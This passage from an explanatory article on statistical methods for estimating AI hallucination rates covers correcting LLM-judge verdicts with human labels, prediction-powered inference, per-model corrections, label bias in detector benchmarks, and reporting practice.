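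Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. With unlimited judge verdicts and equal sensitivity and specificity, both must be above about 0.85 if half the answers are hallucinations, and above about 0.89 if 20% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval. GPT-5-mini would also be accurate enough on the factual answers from Llama-3-8B that Valjakka and colleagues had people label, where its sensitivity was 0.84 and its specificity 0.91.

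They also give an example in which about 200 human labels produce an interval less than ten points wide. Most evaluators will need more labels, because the example assumes unlimited judge verdicts and a corrected accuracy of exactly zero, where the method cuts off the negative half of the interval.

The correction made the reported uncertainty more accurate. In a test that used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate six models' win rates on Chatbot Arena, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. The intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

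Evaluators can also find an interval by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a classifier that judged whether comments from two reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. The researchers resampled the papers 10,000 times. Each time, they drew a new sensitivity and specificity from the range that samples of 70 and 94 would produce, then reapplied the correction. The spread of the results gives the interval.

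### Prediction-powered inference

The second method uses the human sample to measure the judge's average error, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. In the example, it has four steps.

1. The judge grades 1,000 answers and flags 30% of them.
2. People and the judge both grade another 200 random answers from the same model. People find 40 hallucinations (20%), and the judge flags 60 answers (30%).
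3. The evaluator subtracts the human rate from the judge's rate in this sample. The judge is ten points too high.
4. The evaluator subtracts those ten points from the rate for the 1,000 answers, which gives 20%.

Nothing is divided by a small number, so a poor judge can't blow up the estimate. It can still add noise, and a tuned version called PPI++ limits this by choosing how much weight to give the judge:

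estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in the 1,000 answers − flagged rate in the sample)

If λ is 1, this is the four-step method, and if λ is 0, the estimate ignores the judge. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate even when the judge is biased, so the evaluator can choose the λ that gives the smallest variance. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the best value, which for a yes-or-no verdict is

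λ = [*n* / (*n* + *m*)] × θ(1 − θ)(Se + Sp − 1) / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

Here *m* is the size of the human sample. In the example, λ ≈ 0.48. Suppose the sample had by chance contained 44 hallucinations and 66 flagged answers. The human rate would be 22%, but the judge's rate would be three points higher in the sample than in the other 1,000 answers. This suggests that the sample has a higher share of hallucinations than average. With the same λ, the estimate drops to 22 − 0.48 × 3, or about 20.6%.

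The table compares the methods on the original example, with 1,000 judge verdicts and 200 human labels.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 30% | 2.8 |
| Human labels only | 20% | 5.5 |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 20% | 7.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 20% | 5.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.48 | 20% | 4.4 |

Only the tuned version does better than the human labels alone. An evaluator without a judge would need about 310 human labels to get the same margin, so the 1,000 verdicts replace about 110 labels.

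Chen and colleagues proved that, for large random samples, even the untuned method is at least as precise as the correction by sensitivity and specificity. They also compared the methods over 1,000 random splits of human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human labels for 10% of the comparisons. In some comparisons, the 90% intervals from the raw verdicts never contained the true win rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide on average, while those from the sensitivity and specificity correction were 76 to 96 points wide.

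The last figures are weak evidence about factual grading because the judges predicted people's preferences. With denominators of only 0.14 to 0.46, the correction was bound to do badly. PPI++ didn't gain much from these judges either. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human labels in each split would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide without any judge.

*The RAT* (2026) started with 200 human labels for answers to HotpotQA questions and added verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, which often marked failed answers as successes. The paper similarly concludes that many such verdicts can't replace even a modest number of human labels.

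Prediction-powered inference requires the human-labeled sample to resemble the answers that only the judge grades. Suppose the 200 labeled answers came from a harder test with a hallucination rate of 50%. The judge would flag 52.5% of them, which is 2.5 points too high. Subtracting 2.5 points from the judge's rate on the original 1,000 answers would give an estimate of 27.5% instead of 20%. The correction by sensitivity and specificity would still give 20%, provided the judge's error rates were the same on both tests. Lee and colleagues confirmed this difference in simulations. For a single model, though, the evaluator can usually avoid the problem by labeling a random sample of the answers under test.

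### Why two models need two corrections

A judge's error rates can depend on which model wrote the answers, as the 2023 results for InstructGPT and Bing Chat showed, so rates measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's.

Take two invented models. Model A gives short answers. Model B hallucinates less but adds true details, some of which the judge wrongly flags.

| | Model A | Model B |
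|---|---|---|
| True hallucination rate | 25% | 20% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Flagged rate | 26.3% | 30% |
| Corrected with Model A's error rates | 25% | 29.4% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 25% | 20% |

The raw rates rank the models in the wrong order, and the shared correction slightly widens the gap. This correction cannot fix the order because it divides the difference between the two flagged rates by a positive number. Only the separate corrections show that Model B is better.

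*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On biology, Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judge, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
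|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with half the labels per model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction produced an estimate in the wrong direction with high confidence. With the same total number of human labels, PPI++ produced an estimate in the right direction, but it was about three times the true lead and its interval excluded the true value. The estimates from the separate corrections were too uncertain to be useful.

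This test was hard because the judge was given the model's reasoning but neither the final answer nor a reference. Its denominators were therefore very low, at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. A judge with reference answers should do better. But on mathematics, the denominators were higher and didn't clearly differ between the models, and the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points even though the models were practically tied.

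A judge's errors don't always depend on which model it is judging. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge's net bias was −4.1 points on items from Claude and −3.9 on items from three other models. The error rates could still differ between the two groups, because false positives and false negatives offset each other in the net figure. The overall bias of −4.0 points combined 8 false positives with 16 false negatives.

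A sample of 160 sound answers from each model is too small to check reliably whether the judge's error rates match closely enough to share a correction. At that size, two specificities near 0.85 could differ by about eight points through chance alone, and a real difference that large would move a corrected rate in the example by about as much. An evaluator with enough labels to run the check might as well use them to correct each model separately.

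### How faulty labels distort research on detectors

Researchers often test hallucination detectors against automatic labels, as Chatterjee and colleagues did with HIDE. Valjakka and colleagues found ROUGE-L cut-offs of both 0.3 and 0.5 in such papers. When a label is wrong, a correct verdict from the detector counts as a mistake, or an incorrect one counts as correct.

If the label errors are unrelated to the detector's score, they make every detector look worse. In the example with 1,000 answers, 40% of the flagged answers are sound and about 3% of the passed answers are hallucinations. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score only about 0.67 against these labels. The detectors' ranking would stay the same, apart from chance.

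The errors do more damage if they share a cause with the detector's score. *The Illusion of Progress*, by Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, found evidence of this in a test of six detectors. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered between 3,610 and 4,150 questions from each of NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. Each answer got two labels, one from ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 and one from GPT-4o-mini as judge. The table gives the AUROCs for Mistral's answers to NQ-Open.

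| Detector | What it measures | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | internal states | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | internal states over several answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | how improbable the model found its own tokens | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | differences in meaning between answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalized entropy | token uncertainty over several answers | 0.718 | 0.645 |
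| LogDet | internal states | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy rose from fourth place to first, and perplexity fell from third to fifth. Perplexity's score fell by 31%. The paper's figure of 45.9% comes from dividing the drop by the new, lower score instead of the original.

The effect was weaker for Llama. Averaged over the three datasets, three detectors scored higher with the judge's labels, though not all by much, so the paper's conclusion that every method's score dropped is too strong. The ranking still changed, with eRank falling from first to fourth.

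Answer length explains at least some of this. Mistral answers longer than 100 tokens always fell below the ROUGE cut-off, whether or not they were true. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so some of its measured performance came from agreeing with a label that also depended on length. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's NQ-Open answers, without changing the facts, raised the AUROC from 0.852 to as much as 0.964.

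Length may also be a real sign of hallucination, since the answers the judge labeled incorrect tended to be longer. With worked examples in the prompt, the average length of several answers from Mistral reached an AUROC of 0.713 against the judge's labels, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. A new detector should at least beat this length baseline.

To check the judge, three people labeled each of 200 answers from Mistral. The judge caught 95.7% of the hallucinations, but 26% of the answers it flagged were not hallucinations, compared with 60% of those flagged by ROUGE. Janiak and colleagues had picked the sample to include many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these figures can't be used to correct the full results. Both the judge and the annotators also counted refusals as hallucinations, so a detector could raise its score by recognizing refusals.

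### What to report

An evaluator who publishes a hallucination rate should also report what they counted and how often the judge was wrong. A report of the main example could read as follows, with details added where needed.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Factual correctness: one false specific claim makes an answer a hallucination |
| Judge | Exact model version, temperature and full prompt |
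| Abstentions | Separate label; part of the denominator but not hallucinations |
| Human sample | 200 random answers from the same model; annotators did not see the verdicts |
| Error rates | 4 of 40 hallucinations missed; 24 of 160 sound answers flagged |
| Raw result | 300 of 1,000 answers flagged (30%) |
| Estimate | 20%, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 24.4%, from PPI++ |
| Embedding score, if used | Exact encoder version, pooling method, input limit and cut-off |

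The full prompt matters because small changes can affect the error rates a good deal. In *PRISM* (2026), a judge checked for unsupported additions in instructions that a method had recovered from a model's internal activity. The judge's kappa with human labels rose from 0.441 to 0.705 after the researchers rewrote the prompt to state more clearly which additions to penalize. They appear to have measured both values on the same labels, so the second may be too high.

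The instructions given to the human annotators also belong in the report. In the same study, agreement between annotators was 0.532 before the researchers clarified the rules and 0.746 on a second set afterward. If people can't apply a criterion consistently, a correction based on their labels will be unreliable too.

When comparing models, Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and stating whether the same correction was applied to all of them. The interval should be for the difference between the models, and the evaluator should resample questions while keeping both models' answers to each question together. If the judge separates true from false answers poorly, or does so much better for one model than for another, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the method that gives the most favorable result.
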